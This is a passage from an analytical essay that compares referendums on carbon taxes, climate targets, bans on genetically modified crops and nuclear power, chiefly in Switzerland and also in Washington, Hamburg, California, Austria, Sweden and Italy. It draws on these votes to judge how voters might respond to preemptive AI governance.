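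Voters in Washington State have voted on both uses of the revenue. The 2016 initiative would have taxed carbon at $15 a ton, rising to $25 after a year, while cutting the sales tax and paying rebates to low-income working families. Some environmental groups opposed it because it raised no money for clean energy. The 2018 initiative would have charged $15 a ton and spent the proceeds on clean energy, forests and communities that suffer from pollution. Most environmental groups supported it, but oil companies spent about $30 million against it. The yes vote was less than three points higher in 2018 than in 2016.

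Anderson, Marinescu and Shor studied both defeats in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019). Surveys had found that most Americans supported a carbon tax, but the researchers estimated that the campaigns in Washington cut support by 20 percentage points, enough to turn a comfortable majority into a clear loss. Resistance to higher energy prices explained the opposition in the average precinct, while ideology explained 90 percent of the differences between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version and liberals the 2018 version, so each design gained some voters and lost others. The researchers predicted that both would have failed in other states too.

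The Swiss CO2 Act came much closer to passing in June 2021. Parliament had written the law, and opponents forced a referendum on it. It would have allowed a higher levy on heating oil and gas, let importers add more to the price of gasoline and charged passengers 30 to 120 francs for a flight. The government would have returned part of the money to residents. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss ballots, nearly every party except the Swiss People's Party supported the law, as did the cantonal governments, the farmers' union and economiesuisse. Associations of restaurants, car dealers, homeowners and heating oil suppliers opposed it, and so did climate activists in French-speaking Switzerland, who thought it too weak.

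Many people who voted no accepted the forecast. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (2021), 46 percent of them agreed that climate change would cause great damage and high costs unless the country acted more decisively. But 83 percent agreed that the Act would make heating and driving more expensive and weaken the middle class, and 75 percent agreed that it would do little for the climate if Switzerland acted alone. These voters thought the harm was real, *c* was high and *r* was close to zero. When asked for their reasons in their own words, they most often mentioned a poor ratio of costs to benefits, and only 5 percent named the price of gasoline first.

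Early polls had shown high support for the Act. Researchers at IWÖ, an institute at the University of St. Gallen, concluded from a survey of 757 voters that negative emotions had dominated the campaign. They recommend that campaigners talk more about other benefits of climate policy, such as better health.

### A tax on somebody else

In November 2025, the Swiss voted on a Young Socialists initiative for a federal tax of 50 percent on inheritances and gifts, with the first 50 million francs exempt. According to the Swiss federal government's *Initiative for a Future*, the country spends about 2 billion francs a year on climate measures, mostly from charges on fuel that ordinary households pay. The initiative would have raised extra money from a tiny number of very rich families. Its yes share was still less than half that of the CO2 Act, which suggests that voters' own bills were not the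 main obstacle.

gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026) found that 53 percent of voters, including 45 percent of those who voted no, agreed that the richest people, who cause more emissions than average, should contribute more to climate protection. But about 70 percent of all voters thought rich people might leave the country or avoid the tax, costing Switzerland revenue, and as many thought heirs might struggle to keep family companies going. Only 36 percent believed the money would effectively help meet the climate targets.

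Most voters expected the tax to cost them something, through lost revenue and weaker companies. Household income made little difference to support, which was 28 percent among people with a monthly income of 5,000 to 7,000 francs, 24 percent among the poorest and 17 percent among the richest. Yes voters also tended to treat it more as a tax on wealth than as a climate policy. Their main reason was a fairer distribution of wealth for 35 percent and something to do with the climate for 20 percent.

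Support rose with trust in climate researchers, from 7 percent among people with little trust to 37 percent among those with very high trust. Even in that group, most people voted no.

In 2015, 71 percent of Swiss voters had already rejected a 20 percent federal inheritance tax on estates above 2 million francs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Swiss voters reject federal inheritance tax initiative* (2025). The 2025 proposal would have taxed far fewer families, yet it lost by more. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 rate was much higher and most of the money in 2015 would have gone to pensions, but it doesn't suggest that taxing fewer people wins votes.

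The climate fund proposal of March 2026 did not specify who would pay. It would have required the federal government to invest between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly 4 to 8 billion francs according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026). In Swissinfo's *Climate is a concern in Switzerland but no longer a priority*, Cloé Jans of gfs.bern explains that many people feared they would have to pay for it themselves, for example through a higher value-added tax. Switzerland was already arguing about how to fund bigger pensions and a bigger army. Leaving the payer out of the text therefore did not stop voters from worrying that the cost would fall on them.

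In the same article, the political scientist Lena Maria Schaffer points out that 89 percent of people in one international poll want governments to do more about climate change, but they hesitate when the action affects them personally. According to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), another reason for the defeat was that many voters thought the existing climate measures were enough. The fund also got little attention. Between mid-December and mid-February, Swiss media ran 124 reports on it and 416 on an initiative to cut the broadcasting fee.

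In Switzerland, who wrote a proposal seems to matter more than who would pay. The two laws from parliament got 48 and 59 percent of the vote, and the four popular initiatives got between 8 and 30 percent. *After the rejection of the climate fund* (Rinscheid 2026) counts 113 popular initiatives put to a vote this century, of which 14 passed. Committees often launch initiatives to start a debate, and the text is usually more radical than anything parliament would write. Parliament has to find a compromise between several parties, which then recommend a yes vote to their supporters. The failure of the inheritance tax initiative is therefore weaker evidence that voters oppose taxing the rich than it seems, since a milder law from parliament might have done better.

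### A date without a bill

Two years after the CO2 Act failed, 59.1 percent of Swiss voters approved a climate law that commits the country to net zero by 2050. Parliament had offered it as an alternative to a stricter initiative, and the Swiss People's Party forced the referendum. The law relied on subsidies, including about 2 billion francs over ten years to replace old heating systems, and contained no bans or new taxes. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2023* (2023), 88 percent of yes voters agreed that people could switch to cleaner heating without new taxes.

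Turnout, as well as policy design, may help explain why the Swiss rejected the CO2 Act, with its taxes, in 2021 and accepted a climate target with subsidies in 2023. On the same day as the CO2 Act vote, Switzerland also voted on two initiatives against pesticides, which farmers saw as a threat. Keller (2021) argues in *The young people in the supporting role* that the rural and right-wing voters who came out to vote against those initiatives also defeated the CO2 Act. Turnout among people who place themselves on the far right fell from 87 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2023, while on the far left it fell from 62 to 56 percent.

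Turnout fell from 59.7 percent in the 2021 vote on the CO2 Act to 42.5 percent in the 2023 vote on the climate law. The climate law passed with fewer yes votes than the failed CO2 Act had received, about 25 percent of the electorate compared with 29 percent (turnout multiplied by the yes share). The no vote fell much further, from about 31 percent of the electorate to 17 percent.

gfs.bern also attributes the different result to supporters of two center-right parties. Among supporters of the pro-business Liberals, the yes share rose from 37 to 66 percent, and among supporters of the Centre party from 47 to 64 percent. That looks like a change of mind, but these groups voted less in 2023 as well. Turnout among the Liberals' supporters fell from 71 to 43 percent. Counting those who stayed at home, the share who voted yes went from about 26 to 28 percent, and for the Centre it went from 27 to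 28. These are survey estimates, and the people who call themselves Liberals may have changed between the two years. Still, nearly all of the apparent conversion could be opponents staying at home.

The law's design may still have mattered. A subsidy gives opponents less reason to vote than a charge on their car does, and the law may have passed partly because it angered fewer people. Without a similar ballot on which farmers had nothing at stake, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the law's design and how much from the pesticide initiatives.

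Voters can also reject a target. The Young Greens' environmental responsibility initiative of February 2025 named no tax or ban. It would have given Switzerland ten years to bring the environmental damage caused by its consumption within the planet's natural limits, in proportion to its population. About 70 percent voted no. In Swissinfo's *Green vote failure*, Jans attributes the result to the Swiss dislike of bans. The text contained none, but voters seem to have realized that such a short deadline would require some. A deadline 27 years away, like the one in the 2023 law, lets voters hope for cheap technology.

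Voters who approve a target may still refuse to fund it. Since 2023, the Swiss have rejected two proposals to fund their net zero goal. Rinscheid estimates that the country must renovate about 3 percent of its buildings a year to reach the goal, and it now renovates 0.9 percent. A voter could consistently support the goal and dislike both proposals, particularly as both came from the left.

### Two questions to the same voters in Hamburg

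Hamburg voted on two proposals on October 12, 2025, so their results can be compared without the changes in turnout and mood that affect comparisons between years. About 573,000 people voted on the basic income trial described in the previous section and on moving the city's deadline for climate neutrality from 2045 to 2040. Turnout was 43.7 percent for both, and the number of voters differed by only 55, according to the Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein. The trial got 37.3 percent and the climate proposal 53.2 percent, with 304,063 yes votes, enough to clear the quorum of 262,609. At least 91,383 people, about one voter in six, must therefore have supported the climate target but not the trial.

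Voters rejected the trial, which would have cost households very little, but approved the 2040 climate target. Clean Energy Wire's *Hamburg referendum backs more ambitious climate action, 2040 net-zero target* summarizes a study commissioned by the city's environment authority, which found the target technically feasible if the city phased out gas and oil heating, ended industrial gas use and set a speed limit of 30 kilometers an hour everywhere. The mayor, Peter Tschentscher, had warned of driving bans and costly renovations that would burden poorer households. Voters had heard that the target would be expensive, but the proposal itself set annual emission limits without stating a cost, and it required that climate protection be affordable.

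The result fits the idea that people accept a target more readily than an instrument, but it doesn't prove it, because the two proposals differ in too many other ways. The climate proposal moved an existing deadline by five years, while the trial would have started something new. The youth movement Fridays for Future launched the climate proposal, and trade unions and tenants' associations supported it, though the Left was the only party in the city parliament that openly did. Climate change is also an older and better-established forecast than mass unemployment from machines, and many people think it is wrong in principle to pay adults who choose not to work. Any of these differences could explain the 16-point gap. Official totals also don't show which people split their votes, or why.

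So far the target has survived, but the city still has no law setting out how to reach it. The conservative opposition failed to overturn the target in parliament in December 2025. The following June, ntv's *Klimaziel in Gefahr* (2026) reported that the city's emissions were rising again, to more than 12 million tons. A month later, in ntv's *Tschentscher sieht Klimaziele durch Bund gefährdet* (2026), the mayor said that new federal laws were making the target harder to reach. As part of this effort, the city is digging up streets to expand its district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings (Zuschlag (2026), in *Ein Jahr Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid*).

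The opposition leader, Dennis Thering, wants to move Hamburg's climate target back from 2040 to 2045 if he becomes mayor after the 2030 election, which he says would take only a simple vote in parliament. Radio Hamburg's *Thering will Klimaziel 2040 wieder kippen* quotes his prediction that the campaigners could force a referendum on the change but would lose it, because people now know what the earlier date means for the city's finances and companies. He has an interest in saying so, and the prediction is untested. According to Radio Hamburg's *Bürgerschaft streitet über Klimapolitik*, the government plans to present a new climate law in spring 2027. Voters will then see specific measures for the first time, and their opinion of the target may change.

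### Keeping a law that already exists

Washington's legislature put a price on carbon in 2021, after the state's voters had twice refused to do so. Under its Climate Commitment Act, large polluters have had to buy permits since 2023, and the state issues fewer of them each year. Fuel companies passed on some of the cost, and opponents blamed the law for high gasoline prices. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, paid for an initiative to repeal the law, but voters rejected it in November 2024 by about 62 to 38 percent.

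Washington voters said no to all three carbon-price measures, by 59 percent in 2016, 57 percent in 2018 and 62 percent in 2024. The first two votes rejected a new carbon price, and the 2024 vote kept an existing one. Status quo bias alone could explain much of the apparent rise in support since 2018, when only 43 percent backed a carbon price, although the same people need not have voted no each time.

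Other things had also changed by 2024. Households pay for a carbon market through the price of fuel, but they never see the word "tax" on a bill. The market's revenue was paying for buses, ferries and a $200 credit on the electricity bills of many low- and middle-income households, so repeal would have taken these benefits away. In 2018 the oil industry had far outspent the supporters of the carbon fee, while in 2024 the law's defenders had much more money than its opponents. These advantages come partly from the law being in force, because a program that already spends money has beneficiaries who will campaign for it.

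Similarly, most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city center until the city tried it for seven months in 2006. Traffic fell, and in September a narrow majority voted to keep the charge. Carattini, Carvalho and Fankhauser cite cases like this when they recommend trial periods, which can show people that a charge is less expensive and more effective than they expected.

Voters sometimes undo a law that is already in force. On the same ballot in 2024, Washington's voters narrowly approved an initiative to protect access to natural gas, which undid parts of a state law passed that spring. Many homes in the state use gas for heating or cooking, so voters may have seen the new law as the threat and their gas stove as the status quo. Both results make sense if people defend what they already have, such as a bus route or a stove, whether that means keeping a law or undoing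 one.

Of the three explanations, this one has the most direct support, but only from a handful of votes. Visible household costs explain the energy tax vote of 2015 and part of the defeat of the CO2 Act, but they can't explain why a tax on multimillionaires did so badly or why Hamburg chose the more expensive of two proposals. Targets appeal to voters as long as the deadline isn't so close that people can see what it will require, and this explains the Swiss vote of 2023 and the Hamburg vote.

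### A harm that has already begun

Climate policy addresses current harms as well as predicted ones, which limits what we can learn about AI from these votes. When the Swiss voted on the CO2 Act, the federal government's summary, *CO2 Act*, described heat waves, droughts, floods and a lack of snow that the country was already experiencing. Some yes voters were thinking of a dry field or a closed ski lift rather than a forecast. Even so, Jans thinks the subject is too abstract for many voters because the worst effects are about 20 years away.

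Climate campaigners also had decades of broad scientific agreement behind them. The harm from AI is less visible, and experts disagree about the danger, so supporters of preemptive AI governance should expect a harder time on those grounds. However, the cost to households would also be less visible.

The objection to acting alone, which three quarters of the CO2 Act's opponents shared, is at least as strong for AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces the world's total a little, but a country that stops building a dangerous AI system while others continue may not make its own citizens any safer.

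## Will voters forbid a technology that has harmed nobody?

Gene technology is a clearer test than climate policy of whether voters act on a forecast. When Swiss campaigners first tried to restrict genetically modified (GM) plants and animals, in the 1990s, there had been no disaster, and no Swiss farmer grew a GM crop. In the first of two votes, in June 1998, 66.7 percent of Swiss voters rejected a broad ban with no end date. In the second, in November 2005, 55.7 percent approved a narrow five-year ban.

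### The broad ban of 1998

The gene protection initiative would have banned making, buying or selling GM animals, releasing GM organisms into the environment, and patenting GM animals and plants. Laboratories use GM mice to study diseases, so the ban would have affected medical research as well as farming.

The campaign over the Swiss gene protection initiative was the most expensive the country had seen, according to *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (Menzi, 2010). The drug industry, the government and the center-right parties were united against the initiative, while its natural supporters were split. The Social Democrats recommended a yes, but both of their government ministers opposed it. The Farmers' Union recommended a no after a long dispute between conventional and organic farmers. Parliament asked for a milder package of permits, liability rules,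 labels and an ethics committee.

Many voters who feared the technology still voted against the ban. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (Hardmeier and Scheiwiller 1998) analyzes the official post-vote survey, in which 58 percent agreed that releasing GM organisms carried unforeseeable and uncontrollable risks. Of those who agreed, 44 percent voted no anyway. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that gene technology offered new ways to fight AIDS, cancer and other diseases, and 8 percent disagreed. For the worried voters who voted no, *h* in the earlier inequality seemed serious, but *c* included cures they might one day need.

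People who voted no gave similar reasons. About 30 percent wanted to protect research, 28 percent mentioned particular uses, mostly medical, and 22 percent worried about jobs and the economy. Hardly any mentioned farming or food. Opponents had also renamed the proposal the "gene ban initiative", and when interviewers asked what the vote had been about, 56 percent mentioned a ban and only 7 percent mentioned protection.

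So the earlier argument that voters don't miss benefits they have never had needs qualifying. A well-funded campaign got people to imagine losing a cancer drug to the ban, though nobody had yet lost one.

### The five-year pause of 2005

Parliament turned the milder package into a Gene Technology Act, which took effect in 2004. It banned GM farm animals and put GM crops through a strict approval process. Several members wanted to add a moratorium, meaning a ban with an end date, but parliament refused. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups then launched an initiative to keep Swiss farming free of GM plants and animals for five years. The initiative would still allow medical research and imported GM food.

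The government said the moratorium would achieve nothing in practice, since nobody had ever sown a GM crop commercially in Switzerland and the approval process was already strict. The government meant this as an objection, but its argument also implied that voters would lose nothing by voting yes.

The Farmers' Union now campaigned for the ban, partly for commercial reasons. Coleman Brantschen, who studied the groups on both sides, found that farm, consumer and nature organizations saw a ban as the only credible way to market Swiss food as GM-free. The lower house of parliament split evenly, and its president cast the deciding vote against the initiative.

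A poll about a month before the vote found 47 percent in favor, 36 percent against and 17 percent undecided, according to GMWatch's *Swiss likely to approve GM moratorium* (2005). If nobody who had already chosen a side switched, the undecided voters split almost evenly. In California, by contrast, support for Proposition 37, on labeling GM food, collapsed during the campaign. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005* (Hirter and Linder, 2005) reports that the Swiss campaign was lukewarm and that 52 percent of voters had decided at least six weeks before the vote, an unusually high share.

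Hirter and Linder's survey shows that many people voted yes without being sure of harm. Only 52 percent of yes voters agreed that GM food damages health, and 31 percent had no view. But 87 percent of yes voters, and 55 percent of no voters, agreed that a pause for thought made sense because many questions were still open. When asked for their own reasons, 55 percent of yes voters said the technology was still too uncertain.

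Yes voters also gave reasons that had less to do with predicted harm. About a third saw no need for gene technology in farming, 22 percent opposed it on principle, and 19 percent objected to interfering with nature. Voters with those reasons would have voted yes even if scientists had ruled out every risk, so the yes vote overstates how many people were acting on a prediction.

Some answers were also muddled. Among yes voters, 84 percent agreed that consumers should be free to choose between GM and ordinary food, although the ban took that choice away for Swiss produce. Thirteen percent of no voters had voted no because they meant to reject gene technology. If they had all voted yes, support would have been about 61 percent.

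### Why the second ban won

Most voters don't seem to have known that the 2005 ban was narrower, which weakens the obvious explanation for why it passed. Hirter and Linder report that 68 percent of them described it as a general ban on gene technology, and only about a third knew that it covered just Swiss farming. Some may have been speaking loosely to an interviewer. More of them knew about the five-year limit, which 46 percent mentioned without being prompted.

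The ban's scope may have mattered more through its effect on the opponents. The drug companies that had fought hard in 1998 had little to lose from a ban on sowing GM maize, and nobody could plausibly say that it would stop a cancer treatment. Among people who voted No, 69 percent still gave worry about research as a reason. But voters as a whole were evenly divided, at 47 percent each way, on whether the ban endangered Swiss research, whereas almost nobody in 1998 had disputed the opponents' argument about medicine.

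The farmers' change of sides probably did not decide the vote. If it had, support should have risen most in the parties with the strongest rural base, but it rose by about the same amount across parties. Between the two surveys, the yes share rose from 22 to 46 percent among supporters of the Swiss People's Party and from 33 to 55 percent among Christian Democrats, two parties with many farmers among their voters. It rose from 8 to 34 percent among the pro-business Liberals and from 46 to 73 percent among Social Democrats. These groups were small, some with fewer than 50 people, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

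Language region made a bigger difference than party. Between 1998 and 2005, the yes share rose from 19 to 63.5 percent in French-speaking Switzerland, but only from 37 to 52.7 percent in German-speaking Switzerland. In 1998, French speakers had been especially receptive to the argument that gene technology was a key to the future and that a ban would block progress. In 2005, only 15 percent of them knew that the ban covered only Swiss farming, against 37 percent of German speakers, which makes it less likely that they had rejected the first ban to protect science and had never cared for GM crops. Their opinion of the technology may have changed in those seven years, when Europe had several food scares and many protests against GM crops. If so, part of the difference between the two results was not due to the design of the second ban.

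### Bans on what farmers already use

In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected two initiatives against pesticides. The drinking water initiative, which got 39.3 percent of the vote, would have limited farm subsidies mainly to farms that used no pesticides. The other, which got 39.4 percent, would have banned synthetic pesticides within ten years, along with imported food produced with them.

Laboratories had already found pesticide residues in Swiss groundwater, so the evidence of harm was stronger than it had been for GM crops in 2005, but the yes vote was 16 points lower. The main difference is that farmers were already using pesticides and shoppers were already buying food grown with them, so both could see what they stood to lose. The pesticide vote also brought angry rural voters to the polls, which helped to defeat the CO2 Act on the same day.

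| Swiss initiative | What it targeted | Duration | Already in use? | Farmers' Union | Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene protection, 1998 | GM animals, releases and patents | Permanent | Partly, in research | Against | 33.3 |
| GM-free farming, 2005 | GM crops and farm animals | Five years | No | In favor | 55.7 |
| Drinking water, 2021 | Subsidies for farms that use pesticides | Permanent | Yes | Against | 39.3 |
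| Synthetic pesticides, 2021 | Synthetic pesticides and food made with them | Permanent | Yes | Against | 39.4 |

Voters reacted in much the same way on 27 September 2026, when they heavily rejected a food initiative (Hartmann, 2026, *Weniger Fleisch, mehr Pflanzen*). The initiative would have pushed Swiss agriculture toward growing more plants for people to eat, though it was not a ban. The government objected that much of the country's farmland is suitable only for grazing and that farming and diets would have to change within ten years (Südostschweiz, 2026, *Parmelin erläutert Nein des Bundesrates zur Ernährungsinitiative*). Writing for a farmers' association, Hembd had argued in *Neue Etiketten machen aus alten Ideen keine besseren* that the initiative repackaged an idea voters had already turned down in 2021.

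The one ban that won was temporary, stopped something nobody was doing and had the support of farmers. The three that lost had none of these advantages. Four votes are too few to show which advantage mattered most, or whether a ban needs all of them. The surveys give some evidence that the time limit mattered, because many people who voted no liked the idea of a pause, and that the absence of any visible loss did too. I would give less weight to the farmers' support, because support for the ban rose so evenly across the parties. The other Swiss moratorium that won, on new nuclear plants in 1990, came after the Chernobyl accident, so it can't show how people vote when there has been no accident.

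### A five-year ban that will last 25 years

The moratorium was due to end in November 2010. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs to the end of 2030. Field trials and imported GM food remain legal, according to the federal biosafety committee's (EFBS) *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, but no farmer may grow a GM crop commercially.

Supporters of the ban originally argued that the country needed time to answer open questions. The government commissioned a national research program, which ran from 2007 to 2011 and found no environmental risks specific to GM crops. Parliament extended the ban in 2013 anyway. The Swiss government gives the reasons as the public's rejection of GM organisms and the country's position as a producer of GM-free food.

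Each extension also had little organized opposition. When the environment office (BAFU) consulted on one of them, 95 of the 119 organizations that replied were in favor and 13 were against, according to its *Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes zur Verlängerung des Moratoriums*. Farmers who sell GM-free food benefit from the ban, and no Swiss farmer has earned a living from the crops it excludes. Opponents had warned in their 2005 leaflet *Gentech-Moratorium NEIN* that a moratorium only postpones a problem and that the initiative did not specify what anyone should do in the meantime.

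The latest extensions have more to do with gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. Breeders can get the same changes by chance, using radiation or chemicals, and the law has never treated those plants as GM. In 2021 the two chambers disagreed about exempting gene-edited plants from the moratorium. They extended it without an exemption and told the government to draft separate rules for those plants by mid-2024. The draft came in March 2025, too late for parliament to pass a law before the ban expired at the end of that year. A committee proposed two more years, the government asked for five, and economiesuisse's *Gentech-Moratorium* called the five-year extension a new low. The lower house approved it by 153 votes to 42, as Swissinfo reported.

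The European Union has since moved faster than Switzerland. According to naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss science portal, the European Parliament approved a law on 17 June 2026 that treats gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if ordinary breeding could have produced them. The Swiss draft would still require an environmental risk assessment for every gene-edited plant. The industry association scienceindustries says in *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) that this would make the techniques much harder to use. The Farmers' Union (SBV, 2025) campaigned for the 2005 ban but now wants the law to treat the new methods as an opportunity as well as a risk. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), Studer, a plant breeder, says people now argue less about health and the environment than about patents,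 market power and consumer choice.

Opponents of gene editing tried to bring the question back to voters. The Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative (2025), or food protection initiative, would have written into the constitution that gene-edited organisms count as genetically modified. In June 2026 it fell about 3,800 short of the 100,000 valid signatures it needed to reach a vote. The initiative's committee says that thousands more signatures went missing and has filed a criminal complaint, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*.

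Temporary bans can end on time, as the ten-year nuclear moratorium did. But voters who said yes in 2005 because the ban would last only five years have so far ended up with one five times as long. The extensions were legal, and elected politicians debated each one, which a permanent ban would not have required. The end date forced a new decision but did not change who gained from the ban, so it did less than voters might have expected.

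### Proof of harmlessness

Another way to limit a ban is to lift it once there is evidence that the technology is safe. The Millimeterwellen-Initiative (2025) would do this for millimeter waves, the very high radio frequencies that some countries use for their fastest mobile networks. It would bar telecommunications companies from using these frequencies until someone proves that their use has no harmful or annoying effects on people and their natural environment. Its supporters have until 11 May 2027 to collect enough signatures.

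The clause is a strong version of the precautionary principle, with the burden of proof on the technology's supporters. A voter who accepts it doesn't need to estimate *p* and can treat doubt as a reason to support the ban.

Strictly speaking, nobody can prove that something has no harmful effects. Suppose researchers follow 30,000 people who are exposed to the waves and find no cases of a rare illness. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000. In a country of nine million people, there could still be up to 900 cases. A larger study would lower this upper limit but never bring it to zero. Proving that there are no "annoying" effects would be even harder, since a few people who sincerely complain of headaches might be enough for the technology to fail that test.

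The initiative doesn't specify who would judge the proof or how much would be enough, so much would depend on the law parliament wrote to carry out the clause. A lenient law could accept the usual international safety studies, and a strict one could keep the frequencies closed forever.

The Statement on Superintelligence and Anthony Aguirre's alternative wording also put the burden of proof on developers, but they require less, since scientists could in principle meet either standard while some risk remained. The harder problem is getting the evidence. Switzerland can wait for studies from countries that already use millimeter waves, as it could for GM crops, which farmers abroad have grown for decades. If every country banned superintelligence, no country could supply such studies, and developers would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

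Swiss voters have not yet decided on a clause like this one by itself. The 2005 survey suggests it could be popular, because 73 percent of voters accepted that open questions were a reason to wait. The 1998 survey suggests a limit, because many people who thought the risks uncontrollable still refused to give up possible cures. Millimeter waves offer faster downloads, which few people would defend as passionately as a cancer drug. But telecommunications companies also use them for links between masts, so opponents might be able to argue that the ban would disrupt services people already have.

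## Do accidents move voters more than warnings?

Gene technology has never had a disaster, so the Swiss votes on it can't show how much a disaster sways voters. Nuclear power has had three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Citizens voted on reactors before the first accident and after all three, sometimes on nearly the same proposal.

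### Votes on a warning alone

In June 1976, California voted on Proposition 15, an initiative that would have allowed nuclear power only on two conditions. The federal cap of $560 million on compensation after an accident had to be lifted, and two thirds of the state legislature had to confirm that the plants' safety systems worked and that operators could store the waste without eventual harm. Otherwise, existing plants would have had to cut their output to 60 percent of capacity, and later by another ten percentage points each year. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, nuclear power in the state could have ended by June 1987.

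Supporters of Proposition 15, California's 1976 nuclear power initiative, argued that experts disagreed, that a catastrophe was possible, however unlikely, and that the public should therefore decide how much risk to bear. Opponents answered that nuclear power had not killed anybody. Opponents had about $7 million to spend and supporters had $1 million. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)* gives the result as 67.5 percent against.

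RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) reports a two-round survey of more than 1,000 Californian adults, most of whom knew very little about nuclear plants. How much people knew had almost nothing to do with whether they opposed the plants. The belief that best predicted their view was how likely they thought it was that radioactive waste would harm future generations. So the minority who wanted restrictions did care about a predicted harm far beyond their own lifetimes, but they were too few to win. Two thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and voted accordingly, which suggests that the money spent against the restrictions did not decide the result.

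The initiative probably did change the law, though. Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills, two of which barred new plants until a federal agency approved ways to reprocess nuclear fuel and dispose of the most dangerous waste. Existing plants were exempt. According to the law article, the bills might have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. *California's Proposition 15*, by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, similarly attributes the defeat to voters finding the initiative too drastic, though the company had an obvious interest in that explanation.

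The milder law turned out to be strict. The federal government has never given the approval it requires, so California has had a moratorium on new plants for fifty years. Pacific Gas and Electric argued that federal law overrode the moratorium, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1983. *AB 2647* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, explains that the federal government decides whether reactors are safe, but a state may decide whether they make economic sense, and nobody can estimate the cost of a plant whose waste has nowhere to go. This year lawmakers turned a bill to end the moratorium into a bill to study advanced reactors, as ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported.

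In November 1976, voters in Oregon, Colorado and four other states rejected measures similar to Proposition 15. But two years later, about 65 percent of Montana voters approved a measure that required voter consent for any nuclear plant. Montana had no nuclear plants and nobody was about to build one, so its voters gave up very little by approving the restriction.

Austria's case is harder to explain away because its nuclear plant was already built. Parliament had unanimously ordered a nuclear power station, and the one at Zwentendorf on the Danube was finished by 1978 at a cost of about €1.4 billion in today's money. On 5 November 1978, Austrians rejected a law that would have let it start up, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709 (50.5 to 49.5 percent), with a turnout of 64 percent. The following month parliament banned nuclear fission for power generation. The plant has never operated, and the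 utilities built a coal-fired power station nearby.

Party politics may well have tipped the Austrian vote against the plant. The chancellor, the Social Democrat Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. If 15,035 people had switched sides, the plant would have opened. Protest was also strongest in Vorarlberg, in the far west, where about 85 percent voted no. People there had been fighting a plant that the Swiss planned just across the border. Kreisky stayed on and won a larger majority the next year. The result suggests that close to half of the voters were ready to give up a finished power station over a predicted harm, and that something else may have supplied the last few thousand votes.

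In February 1979, less than six weeks before Three Mile Island, 48.8 percent of Swiss voters supported an initiative that would have made nuclear plants subject to approval by people living nearby. Parliament had written a milder law that made companies prove a new plant was needed, and in May about 69 percent of voters approved it. As in California, voters rejected the strict proposal and the politicians' alternative became law.

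### After Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 released little radiation, and no one is known to have died in it. Yet within days, Sweden's opposition Social Democrats, who had resisted a referendum on nuclear power, agreed to one, partly to keep the issue out of that year's election. Disputes over nuclear power had already brought down a Swedish government in 1978.

Sweden held an advisory vote on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, and all three options on the ballot would have ended it eventually. Two options, which won 18.9 and 39.1 percent, allowed up to twelve reactors and a gradual exit. The third, which won 38.7 percent, would have stopped at the six reactors already running and closed them within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. The plan let companies finish the reactors they had started, so the number in operation had doubled to twelve by 1985.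 In 2010, with ten still running, parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors, and in November 2023 it voted to remove the limit on the number of reactors.

Oregon allows a more direct comparison because it voted on nuclear plants both before and after Three Mile Island. The state's 1976 measure got about 42 percent. In November 1980, a measure that blocked new plants until the country had a permanent waste site, and then required a public vote, passed with about 53 percent. The accident probably accounts for part of that 11-point rise, but the 1980 measure was also simpler, and closer to California's milder law than to Proposition 15. In Maine, 18 months after the accident, about 59 percent of voters chose to keep the state's only nuclear plant running.

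### Italy votes twice

Italy's first nuclear vote came on 8 November 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl had spread fallout over much of Europe. Voters could only repeal parts of existing laws, and none of the three nuclear questions mentioned closing a reactor. The questions were whether to end a government committee's power to choose sites when regional authorities failed to, end payments to towns that hosted plants, and stop the state electricity company, ENEL, from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. Each repeal won between 72 and 81 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 65 percent. The government treated this as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its plants.

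Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new nuclear plants in Italy, and in 2010 its opponents collected signatures for a referendum to stop them. The Fukushima accident happened three months before the vote, which the opponents could not have foreseen, so this is about as close to an experiment as nuclear politics offers. The government suspended its plans and then repealed much of its own law, hoping to make the vote unnecessary. Berlusconi said openly that Italians were frightened and that the question could return in a year or two, when they had calmed down. The courts let the vote go ahead.

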